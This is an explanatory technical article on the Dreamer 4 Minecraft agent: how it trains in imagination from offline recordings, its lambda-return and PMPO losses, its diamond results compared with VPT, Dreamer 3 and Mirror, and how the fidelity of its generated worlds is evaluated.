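Dreamer 4's scenes stay consistent for only 9.6 seconds, but a policy can practise a short task, such as chopping a tree, without playing a whole game each time. Hafner and colleagues build the agent in three phases. They first train the world model on video and recorded actions. They then add small networks that learn to copy the players and to recognise when a task is complete. Finally, they improve the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts that the world model generates. All three phases use offline data, so the agent doesn't act in the real game until its training is over.

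### From a simulator to a cloned player

In the first phase, the tokenizer learns to compress frames, and the dynamics model learns by shortcut forcing to predict the next latent from earlier latents and actions. The resulting world model can simulate Minecraft but has no goals. It can learn as much about the game from a player wandering around as from one looking for diamonds.

For the second phase, Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a stone pickaxe and opening a furnace. The recordings include a log of game events, which the researchers used to assign a reward whenever a player completed a task and none otherwise.

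They then add *agent tokens* to the transformer at every time step. The input to these tokens is a code for the current task, and the output is a vector $y_t$. Two small networks, called *heads*, work from this vector. The policy head gives the probability of each possible action $a$, and the reward head predicts the reward $r$. Both train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p_\theta(a_{t+n}\mid y_t)-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p_\theta(r_{t+n}\mid y_t)$$

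The first sum is behaviour cloning. It is small when the policy head gives a high probability to what the player did at the current step and the next eight. The second sum does the same for rewards. In this phase the transformer trains on the new loss too, and it continues to train on next-frame prediction so that it doesn't lose its ability to simulate the game.

Half of the clips in this phase are a random sample of the recordings, and the other half show a player completing one of the tasks. The policy head learns only from the task clips, so it doesn't copy aimless play. The next-frame prediction loss applies only to the random clips. Players find ore far more often in the task clips than they normally do, so a world model also trained on those clips would generate futures that are too optimistic.

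### Why the world model has no access to the task

The agent tokens can draw on the picture, the actions and each other, but no other token can draw on them. If $q$ is the task and $z$ a latent, the world model therefore computes

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t})\qquad\text{rather than}\qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t},q)$$

The task labels come from what players went on to do, so they contain information about the future. A clip labelled "mine a diamond" is much more likely than other clips to end with a diamond. If the world model were given the label, it could predict a diamond whatever keys the player pressed, and a policy trained in that model could collect the reward while standing still.

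Hafner and colleagues call this *causal confusion*. With one-way attention, the task can change the imagined world only by changing the policy's actions. The captions in DeepMind's robotics example for Genie 4 lack this safeguard.

### One rollout, step by step

For the third phase, Hafner and colleagues add a *value head*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They also store a frozen copy of the cloned policy. A rollout then proceeds as follows:

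1. The transformer processes a recorded clip and a task. The clip serves as the context.
2. The policy head gives a probability for each key and mouse movement, and the system samples an action.
3. The dynamics model starts from noise and generates the next latent in four passes, using the context and the action.
4. The reward head predicts the reward for this step, and the value head estimates the reward that will follow.
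5. The system adds the action and the latent to the history and returns to step 2.

Hafner and colleagues don't say how many steps a rollout has in Dreamer 4. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists 15 steps per rollout for Dreamer 3, which would be three quarters of a second in Minecraft.

Starting from recordings lets the policy practise late stages of the game from the beginning of its training. A player in one clip may already be standing at a furnace with iron ore, so the policy can practise smelting even if it would rarely find iron by itself. Earlier versions of Dreamer started several rollouts from each context. Dreamer 4 starts only one, which saves memory and lets each batch cover more situations.

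Only the policy and value heads are trained during this phase, while the transformer stays frozen. This requires less computation and protects the simulator, because the same transformer generates the world and supplies the policy's features. If reinforcement learning changed it without restraint, the simulated game could change too. Hafner and colleagues also tried training the whole transformer, which brought small additional gains but required more computation. They also had to keep applying the losses for next-frame prediction, rewards and the cloned policy to preserve those functions.

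The reward head now replaces the real game in determining whether the agent has succeeded. Hafner and colleagues write on their project page that the head accurately recognises completed tasks in imagined scenes. They support this with sample sequences but do not report an error rate.

### How the value head looks past the end of a rollout

A short rollout often ends before any reward arrives. To score its actions anyway, Dreamer 4 combines the predicted rewards $r_t$ with the value estimates $v_t$ in a *lambda-return*, which it computes backwards from the last step $T$:

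$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\big),\qquad R_T=v_T$$

Here $\gamma=0.997$ is the discount, and $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout. At $\lambda=0$, the return uses one predicted reward and the value head's estimate for the next state. At $\lambda=1$, it uses every reward up to the end of the rollout and only the last value estimate. A low $\lambda$ makes the return more sensitive to errors in the value head, and a high one makes it more sensitive to chance events in the rollout.

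(Hafner and colleagues print $v_t$ where the standard formula, given here, has $v_{t+1}$. With their other definitions this is probably a slip. At $\lambda=0$, the target for a state's value would contain that same value and no information about the next state.)

Suppose the task is to mine logs, and a rollout has three steps. In the first, a log breaks and the reward head predicts 1. The second action turns the camera away from the tree, and the third turns it partly back. The example uses $\lambda=0.95$, the Dreamer 3 setting, because Hafner and colleagues don't give one for Dreamer 4. The value estimate for the state after the third step is 0.3, so $R_4=0.3$, and the other returns follow:

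$$R_3=0+0.997\times0.3=0.299$$

$$R_2=0+0.997\,(0.05\times0.2+0.95\times0.299)=0.293$$

$$R_1=1+0.997\,(0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.293)=1.303$$

The *advantage* of an action, $A_t=R_t-v_t$, is the difference between the return and the value head's estimate before the action.

| Step | Action | Reward $r_t$ | Value $v_t$ | Return $R_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks the log | 1 | 0.8 | 1.303 | +0.503 |
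| 2 | turns away | 0 | 0.5 | 0.293 | −0.207 |
| 3 | turns partly back | 0 | 0.2 | 0.299 | +0.099 |

The value head learns to predict these returns, which passes information about a reward back to states many steps earlier. Suppose rollouts last 15 steps and a log will break in 60 steps. A rollout that starts 10 steps before the break contains the reward, so the value head learns that its starting state is worth about 0.97. Another rollout starts 25 steps before the break and ends in that state. It contains no reward, but its final value estimate is 0.97, so the value head learns that its starting state is worth about 0.93. After more rounds, the state 60 steps before the break has a value of about 0.84, even though no rollout covered all 60 steps.

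The discount $\gamma$ sets a second limit. When $\gamma$ is 0.997, the weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 333, so people describe this discount as a horizon of 333 steps. That is about 17 seconds at 20 steps a second. A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, to 37 per cent at 333 steps and 5 per cent at 1,000.

But a diamond is about 24,000 steps from the start of the game, and a discount factor of 0.997 per step shrinks its reward to roughly $0.997^{24000} \approx 5\times10^{-32}$ of its value. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore be too small to teach the policy to chop its first tree. The 20 shorter tasks avoid this problem. When the finished agent plays the real game, it follows these tasks in a fixed order written by the researchers. But each value estimate covers only the current task, so the policy gets no credit for gathering wood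 beside a cave where it will soon need to mine stone.

### Learning from the sign of the advantage

Many reinforcement-learning methods change the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage. A task with large returns then has more influence on the policy than a task with small ones, unless the programmer rescales them. Dreamer 4 uses PMPO, a method from Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, which in this setting needs only the sign of the advantage. It puts each imagined state $s$, with its action $a$, into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ if the advantage is zero or positive and into a set $\mathcal{D}^-$ if it is negative. The loss for the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

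$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-\cup\,\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set in its subscript, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$. Reducing this loss makes the bad actions less likely and the good ones more likely. The last term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the frozen copy of the cloned policy, averaged over all imagined states.

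Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage, so tasks with large returns don't dominate and it doesn't have to normalise its returns. In the example with the logs, breaking the log and turning partly back count equally, although one advantage is five times the other. The drawback is that if an advantage is almost zero, its sign may depend mostly on a small error in the value head, yet the action counts as much as one with a large advantage. These errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts if they are random, but not if the value head is consistently wrong about certain situations.

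Averaging the good and bad actions separately prevents the more common kind from outweighing the other. Suppose 950 of 1,000 imagined actions have negative advantages. In a single average, the 50 good ones would make up 5 per cent of the signal. With $\alpha=0.5$, each set contributes half, so each good action counts 19 times as much as a bad one.

The penalty has a mathematical connection to learning from bad actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the probability $p(S\mid a,s)$ that action $a$ succeeds in state $s$. They want a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,p(S\mid a,s)$. To fit one, they maximise

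$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[p(S\mid a,s)\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

If only failures $S'$ are known, they can write $p(S)$ as $1-p(S')$, and the expression splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[p(S'\mid a,s)\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second part makes failed actions less likely. The first part equals $-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$ plus a constant, so it keeps the policy close to the reference. Without this penalty, training could lower the loss indefinitely by pushing the probability of a bad action towards zero, and nothing would determine which actions should replace it. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' control tasks, learning from bad actions alone could quickly collapse without the penalty.

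Hafner and colleagues reverse the order of the two policies in the KL penalty. Suppose that in front of a tree, the cloned policy ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ below) chops with probability 50 per cent, walks on with 49.9 per cent and throws away its axe with 0.1 per cent. One new policy chops 99.8 per cent of the time and does each of the other two 0.1 per cent of the time. Another chops half the time, walks on a quarter of the time and throws away the axe a quarter of the time. The original penalty, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, is 2.75 for the first and only 0.34 for the second, because it mainly penalises a policy for abandoning something the cloned policy often does. The reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}]$, is 0.68 for the first and 1.21 for the second, which often throws away the axe when the cloned policy rarely does.

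The reversed version therefore lets the policy settle on the best of the actions players take but penalizes it heavily for choosing actions they almost never take. This suits offline data because the world model was trained on few examples of what follows rare actions, so its predictions about them are probably worse. The penalty makes the policy less likely to exploit these errors but cannot rule it out, because the model can also mispredict the results of common actions.

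Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tested what bad examples add when the data are fixed. They had 140,000 episodes of an agent learning to stack objects, and used a value function to label actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. A policy that copied all the episodes achieved an average reward of 24, and one trained only on the good actions achieved 27. Copying all the episodes while also training the policy to avoid the bad actions achieved 77, and adding the good actions raised this to 93. They built the dataset to make the effect strong, so ordinary data may show a smaller gain. The combination of all three closely resembles Dreamer 4's loss, but Dreamer 4 takes its good and bad actions from imagined rollouts.

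When Abdolmaleki and colleagues used both good and bad actions in their control tasks, they generally needed a $\beta$ above 0.5 for the best results. Dreamer 4 uses 0.3, but the two values aren't directly comparable because Dreamer 4 reverses the penalty and keeps its reference fixed, whereas in those tasks their reference changed as the policy improved.

### Dreamer 3 and learning from new experience

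Dreamer 3 also trains its policy in imagination, but it keeps returning to the real environment. It acts for a while, stores the results, updates its world model, trains the policy on imagined rollouts and then acts again with the improved policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that a single configuration of this algorithm outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

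DreamerV3's world model is a small recurrent network of the kind introduced with PlaNet. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains that the policy and value networks work from this model's latent state, which is also used to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer so that the model could fit more varied data.

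| | Dreamer 3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft experience | 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Input | 64 × 64 images and a list of items held | 640 × 360 images |
| Crafting | a single abstract command | mouse and keyboard in the game's menus |
| Starting policy | untrained | cloned from players |
| Differences in the size of returns | normalised | ignored, since PMPO uses only the sign |
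| Additional term in the policy loss | bonus for varied actions | penalty for leaving the cloned policy |

The last row reflects where each agent's data come from. Dreamer 3 has to discover for itself how to get wood and what a pickaxe does, so it benefits from trying varied actions. Dreamer 4 never sees the real result of an unusual action, so variety for its own sake mostly takes it into situations that its world model predicts less accurately.

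New experience also corrects the model's mistakes. If Dreamer 3's model wrongly predicts that hitting a stone with bare hands yields a diamond, the policy will learn to hit stones. When the policy next plays the real game, it gets no diamonds from hitting stones, and the model trains on that result. Dreamer 4's policy could repeat the same mistake throughout its training if no recording contradicts the prediction.

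The drawback is that the agent must interact with the real environment. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer 3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. A game can run for nine days and restart whenever the character dies, but a half-trained robot could damage itself or injure someone. People would also have to reset the scene and judge each attempt. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective real experience to Dreamer 4 in future, which would lie between the two approaches.

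### Planning at the moment of decision

An agent can also use a world model without training a policy in it. PlaNet searched through possible action sequences before each move. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, lists this kind of planning separately from policy training in imagination.

Planning adapts easily to a new goal because the programmer only has to change how the search scores outcomes, whereas a policy may need more training. Planning can also use more computation for a difficult decision, while a policy normally uses the same amount at every step.

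With a large video model, though, the search is very slow. A planner that tried 1,000 sequences of 15 actions would need 15,000 imagined frames for a single decision. At 21.4 frames a second, Dreamer 4 would take nearly 12 minutes to generate them, while Minecraft takes an action every 50 milliseconds. Running sequences in parallel would help, but the search would have to be about 14,000 times faster to keep up. A planner can try fewer sequences if a policy suggests promising ones, but that policy also needs training.

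The simplest planners have another weakness, which Murphy discusses under open-loop planning. When they compare options, they commit to a whole sequence of actions, even though chance events may call for a different response halfway through. Planning again after every step reduces the problem but requires repeating the search. A policy chooses each action from the latest observation, so during imagination training it also learns to react to surprises.

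Imagination training does most of this computation in advance. When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, it encodes the current picture, runs the transformer and samples an action from the policy head, without generating any future frames. It still has to run the 1.6-billion-parameter transformer for every action because the policy head depends on the transformer's features. That may be too much computation for a small robot without a powerful onboard processor.

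### Making rollouts cheaper

*Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate, much smaller policy for this reason. The actor and critic together have 7.5 million parameters, compared with 67 million for the world model, and the finished policy can run without the world model. The paper's main contribution is a faster way to generate the rollouts.

In an ordinary rollout, the world model must finish a frame before the policy can choose an action, and it needs that action to start the next frame. Each frame takes several denoising passes, so the sequential passes add up quickly. Horizon Imagination instead denoises several future frames at once, always keeping nearer frames less noisy than later ones. The policy chooses provisional actions from the unfinished frames and revises them as the frames become clearer, so it has to train on noisy frames as well as clean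 ones.

Revising the actions can make the rollout unstable. If the policy is undecided between jumping and waiting, choosing at random again on every pass would keep switching the action, and each switch would change the frames that follow. Cohen and colleagues therefore draw the random numbers once and reuse them on every pass. With two actions, this works like drawing 0.3 and jumping whenever the probability of jumping is above 0.3. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as the picture clears, the action stays the same, whereas two separate draws would give different actions half the time. The method extends to any number of actions, and each action still occurs with the probability the policy gives it.

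Cohen and colleagues tested Horizon Imagination on four Atari games and four 3D environments from a benchmark called Craftium, with five training runs for each. The standard method used 32 passes to generate 32 frames. Horizon Imagination used 16, or half a pass per frame, and the agents performed about as well. Halving the passes cut training time on Atari only from about 27 hours to 19, because the agent also has to collect real experience and train its tokenizer and world model. When Cohen and colleagues went back to fresh random choices at every pass, performance dropped substantially and collapsed in two of the Atari games, Boxing and Gopher.

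The method should in principle suit Dreamer 4, which already gives each frame its own noise level and uses discrete keys and mouse movements. But the policy would have to learn from unfinished frames, and Dreamer 4's policy head uses frozen features. The tests also don't show how much quality would be lost in a harder game. In the tested environments, one pass per frame was usually enough, while Dreamer 4 uses four. Cohen and colleagues' agents had only 97 million parameters in total. They also trained online, so new experience could correct errors introduced by the lower-compute rollouts.

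## What Dreamer 4 achieved from offline data

Dreamer 4's policy learned without acting in Minecraft and first played the real game when it was tested. Hafner and colleagues call this test the offline diamond challenge. An agent may learn from the 2,541 hours of human play that OpenAI recorded for VPT. It then plays 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The agent receives only the screen image and acts only through the mouse and keyboard.

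### Why a diamond is hard to get

In Minecraft, a player needs the right tool to get the material for the next tool. The player punches a tree for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. To make the iron pickaxe, the player must also build a furnace and smelt three iron ingots. Diamonds lie deep underground, usually hidden behind other rock.

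Hafner and colleagues' figure of 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, for an experienced player may overstate how quickly people find diamonds. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's work on VPT, in which players given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds in only 15 per cent of attempts. The hour-long test gives an agent more time, enough for 72,000 actions.

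### The results

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with several agents that only copy players. One was a version of VPT (Video PreTraining) that OpenAI had trained on YouTube videos with inferred actions and then trained further on the early part of the game. The researchers also trained policies from scratch to copy players in the relevant parts of the recordings, with and without a code for the current task. Another agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images. The last was Dreamer 4's own policy before imagination training, which copies players using the world model's internal features.

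The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | VPT | Gemma 3 | Cloning, no tasks | Cloning | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0 | 94.1 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 76.7 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
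| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0 | 42.4 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

VPT never made a pickaxe. It obtained a little iron anyway, through lucky events such as finding a chest that contained some.

### What pretraining and imagination training each added

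Imagination training started from the policy in the second-last column, so the difference between the last two columns is what it added. The success rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the margin of error on this difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance variation between test episodes cannot explain it. However, Hafner and colleagues report only one result for each agent, and a second training run might have given different numbers.

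Imagination training barely changed success rates on early milestones, because the cloned policy already reached them in nearly every episode. Most of the gain came from smelting and crafting. The cloned policy obtained ingots about 44 per cent as often as it obtained iron ore, and imagination training raised this to 59 per cent. The rate of turning ingots into a pickaxe rose from 61 to 73 per cent. These improvements multiply because an agent has to succeed at every step. Dreamer 4 was also faster, obtaining its iron pickaxe after an average of 13.3 minutes in successful episodes, compared with 17.0 for the cloned policy.

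Pretraining raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe more than imagination training did. A policy cloned from scratch made the pickaxe in 0.6 per cent of episodes, while one cloned starting from the pretrained world model made it in 16.9 per cent. Some of this gain may come from additional footage, because the world model was trained on all the recordings and the policy from scratch was trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks.

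The Gemma 3 agent reached 11.2 per cent, although its pretraining had used far more data and computation. Hafner and colleagues conclude that learning to predict video also teaches a network things that help it make decisions. That is plausible, but the world model, unlike Gemma, had been trained specifically on Minecraft. The comparison therefore can't show whether video prediction is better preparation in general, or whether any model would benefit as much from 2,541 hours of the game it will play.

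The comparison also lacks an agent trained by reinforcement learning directly on the recordings, without a world model. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' stacking experiment, a policy did much better than plain copying by learning to avoid the bad actions in a fixed dataset. Something similar might work in Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues show that imagination training improves on behaviour cloning, but they don't show how much of the improvement requires imagined rollouts.

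### Seven diamonds in a thousand hours

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about 7 of its 1,000 episodes, a rate of 0.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4 per cent, or one successful episode for every 70 to 350 hours of play. This shows that an agent can learn the task from offline data, but the agent is still far from reliable.

The evidence that imagination training helped is weaker for diamonds than for the iron pickaxe. The cloned policy found no diamonds in 1,000 episodes, while the policy trained in imagination succeeded seven times. If both policies had the same small probability of success, all seven successes would come from one policy about 1 time in 64. Imagination training therefore probably helped, but seven successes are too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

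Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in about 290 episodes but found a diamond in only one in 40 of them. It had 47 minutes left on average when it finished the pickaxe. The successful episodes reached their diamond after 20.7 minutes on average. This is surprisingly early, because an agent that searched steadily for the rest of the hour should also find some diamonds near the end. Dreamer 4 may instead get lost or stuck, or die and lose its tools.

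The recordings contain little footage of this last step. Ryu and colleagues searched 2,212 hours of them for the play that led up to each item, and found 153 hours for cobblestone, 68 for iron ore and only 9.5 for diamonds. Copying players can teach an agent how to mine a diamond in front of it, but there may be too few examples to teach it where to look.

Agents built on language models also have trouble getting from the iron pickaxe to a diamond. *EviCraft* (2026) tests such agents, some of which can use only what they have perceived in the game. Among the smaller models with this restriction, 82 to 92 per cent of runs reached the iron pickaxe, but only 32 to 40 per cent reached a diamond. When the agents could also use the game's loaded state, which presumably includes blocks they cannot see, 76 to 94 per cent of runs reached a diamond. These agents played under different conditions, so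 their success rates are not comparable with Dreamer 4's. But the drop between pickaxe and diamond suggests that searching for hidden things is hard in itself, and not only for a policy with a 9.6-second memory.

### A hundred times less data

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 outperforms VPT with 100 times less data. They compare its 2,541 hours with VPT's 270,000 hours of YouTube video, a ratio of 106. Ryu and colleagues put VPT's web video at only 70,000 hours, which would lower the ratio to about 28. OpenAI probably collected 270,000 hours and kept 70,000 after filtering out unsuitable clips.

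Dreamer 4 beat VPT with less data, but little of that advantage came from the world model. The policy trained from scratch by behavioural cloning, without task codes, used no world model and even fewer recordings than Dreamer 4. It still made a crafting table in 64 per cent of episodes, compared with VPT's 5 per cent, though VPT collected logs more often. Hafner and colleagues regard this policy as directly comparable with VPT because neither receives a task.

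The two datasets also differ in quality. The paid players' recordings include their actual key presses, whereas the key presses for the YouTube videos were inferred. VPT also used images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which small items in a crafting menu are hard to recognise, while Dreamer 4 used images of 640 by 360. The comparison is good evidence that a few thousand hours of accurately labelled play can be more useful than a much larger collection of web video, but it does not show that world models need 100 times less data than behaviour cloning.

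### Help from people and from the game's records

Dreamer 4 did not have to discover how to get a diamond, because its training recordings include people doing it, the game's event log supplied its rewards, and the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of 25 instructions at test time. The sequence begins with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks, and ends with mining diamonds for the rest of the episode.

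The instructions include building a new crafting table three times. A person might walk back to the old one, but an agent with a 9.6-second memory would soon forget where the table was. Building a new one avoids this problem, though Hafner and colleagues don't explain the choice.

Hafner and colleagues found that the policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of episodes with task codes and 0.1 per cent without them. Imagination training made a smaller difference than the task codes did. They write that the diamonds show that the agent learned successful long-horizon strategies. The agent did learn to carry out a long series of steps in worlds it had never seen, but the researchers chose the steps and their order.

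Ryu and colleagues point out that the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain what decides when each instruction is complete. The inventory alone cannot show whether the agent has completed some of the steps, such as using a stone pickaxe. If the test program took this information from the game's internal records rather than from Dreamer 4's own reward head, the agent indirectly received more than the pixels on its screen.

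### Diamonds from online play

Two earlier agents had found diamonds by practising in the game itself. After OpenAI trained VPT further with 194,000 hours of online reinforcement learning, the agent could find diamonds and make diamond pickaxes. Dreamer 3 needed 1,400 hours of its own play and no recordings of people. Hafner and colleagues believe it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum (a planned series of lessons).

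Dreamer 3 played an easier version of the game, with simpler crafting, a list of the items it held and blocks that broke faster. But according to Ryu and colleagues, its episodes ended after 30 minutes or at the first death, while VPT and Dreamer 4 had an hour and respawned after dying.

These rules affect the scores considerably. An online-learning agent from Ryu and colleagues made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent of episodes under the rules that allow an hour of play. When they cut the same episodes off at 30 minutes or the first death, the rate fell to 8.6 per cent. The success rates of Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 therefore do not show which method is better. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds without demonstrations, whereas Dreamer 4 learned to do so without practising in the game.

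### Where the record stands

Dreamer 4 no longer has the best offline result. In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that an agent called Mirror obtained diamonds in seven of 128 hour-long episodes, or 5.5 per cent. Dreamer 4 also succeeded in seven episodes, but over far more attempts. Mirror's 95 per cent interval, roughly 2 to 11 per cent, lies entirely above Dreamer 4's.

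Mirror doesn't use imagination training. A video model, the planner, generates the next 1.6 seconds of what a skilled player would see. A second network then works out which mouse and keyboard actions would produce that video. The agent carries out actions from this plan, looks at the real result and plans again. Ryu and colleagues compare the two designs with an identity from probability theory:

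$$\underbrace{p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},q)}_{\text{planner}}\;\underbrace{p(a_t\mid o_{\le t},o_{t+1})}_{\text{action model}}=\underbrace{p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_t)}_{\text{world model}}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t},q)}_{\text{policy}}$$

Here $q$ is the task. Both sides give the joint probability of the next action and the next frame, but they divide the learning differently. In Mirror, the planner has to learn both how the game responds and what a good player does next, but it can do so from video without recorded actions. Only the action model needs action labels, and its task is fairly simple because it only has to infer the action from a change it is given as input. Dreamer 4's policy has to learn what to do from demonstrations with recorded actions before it can improve on them in imagination.

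Ryu and colleagues take their result as support for this division, but Mirror and Dreamer 4 differ in many other ways. Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters and started from Cosmos3-Nano, a video model that Nvidia had already trained, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and learned only from Minecraft. Mirror's action model trained on about 3,000 hours of labelled play, slightly more than Dreamer 4 had. Ryu and colleagues also enlarged the mouse cursor and the row of items at the bottom of the screen, because the network that compresses the frames tended to blur them.

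The instructions differ too. Since Dreamer 4's code is not public, Ryu and colleagues wrote their own program to choose the next step. It reads the agent's inventory and health and works backwards from the diamond to find the first missing item. If the agent dies and loses everything, the program sends it back to collect wood. Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4's sequence as linear. If that means the sequence never returns to earlier steps, an agent that died after making its iron pickaxe would spend the rest of the hour looking for diamonds without one. Deaths are common enough for this to matter. Ryu and colleagues' online agent died within the first half hour in 48 of 128 episodes.

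Mirror shows that an agent trained on offline data can get diamonds without imagination training. But Ryu and colleagues did not try this training with their larger pretrained model or give Dreamer 4 their step-by-step program, so their results don't show that imagination training is the weaker method.

Other Minecraft results from 2026 aren't directly comparable to Dreamer 4's. The start-up Pantograph trained a model on about 500,000 hours of video. Alex, one of its founders, wrote that the model can pursue new goals without further training, whereas Dreamer needs a hand-written reward for each task. Alex gave no success rate for diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that act by writing programs (2,783 programs in all), which is a different problem from choosing mouse movements from pixels.

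Independent researchers have rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4 but have not reproduced its success in collecting diamonds in Minecraft. The most ambitious attempt is OpenDreamer, which a small team released in July 2026 with support from the company Reactor. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), the release includes the tokenizer and dynamics model for Minecraft, but not yet the code that trains an agent. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* does include imagination training, but its current agent only catches a ball in a cup in a simple simulation. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* also replaces Minecraft with simulated control tasks, and its developers say that it is not a complete reproduction. For now, the 0.7 per cent success rate comes only from Hafner and colleagues' own test. Outsiders can watch four uncut recordings of the agent's play but cannot run the agent.

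## How closely generated worlds match real ones

Dreamer 4's policy trained in a generated Minecraft and then made iron pickaxes in the real game, so the two worlds must match in many ways. Convincing pictures are only weak evidence that they match. For example, a model might respond to a left turn with a sharp, detailed view of what lies to the player's right. A viewer who doesn't know which way the player turned will see nothing wrong, but an agent that practises in this model will learn to turn the wrong way.

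### What video scores measure

The FVD, the usual score for generated video, cannot detect this error. To compute it, researchers run real and generated clips through a video-recognition network, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers for the real clips ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

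The first term of the FVD grows if the generated clips differ from real ones on average, for example because they are blurry. The second grows if they vary too little or in the wrong ways. Neither term contains the actions. If a test set has 500 left turns and 500 right turns, and a model generates each one perfectly but swaps left and right, the two collections of clips are the same and the FVD is zero.

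PSNR and SSIM would detect the swap, because they compare each generated frame with the real frame that followed the same action. But they give every part of the frame equal weight. In a frame of 640 by 360 pixels, a digit that shows how many planks the player holds might cover 10 by 14 pixels, or 0.06 per cent of the frame. If those pixels were as wrong as possible and the rest were perfect, the PSNR would still be 32 decibels, which is usually a good score. These measures also penalise a model for generating a legitimate alternative, such as a monster that steps left when the recorded one stepped right.

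Wu and colleagues separate two properties that such scores tend to mix. A video is coherent over time if each frame follows smoothly from the one before, and it is consistent if all the frames could show one world with stable objects and rules. For example, a video in which a stack of planks slowly turns into stone is coherent but inconsistent.

### Sixteen tasks in generated Minecraft

A person who plays inside a model can test directly whether actions have the right consequences. Hafner and colleagues chose 16 Minecraft tasks, such as digging a pit, chopping a tree, riding a boat, using a furnace, and looking away from an object and back. For each task, every model started from the same picture, and a player with a mouse and keyboard tried to complete the task in the generated game. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the large version of Oasis, and none in the small version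 of Oasis or in Lucid-v1.

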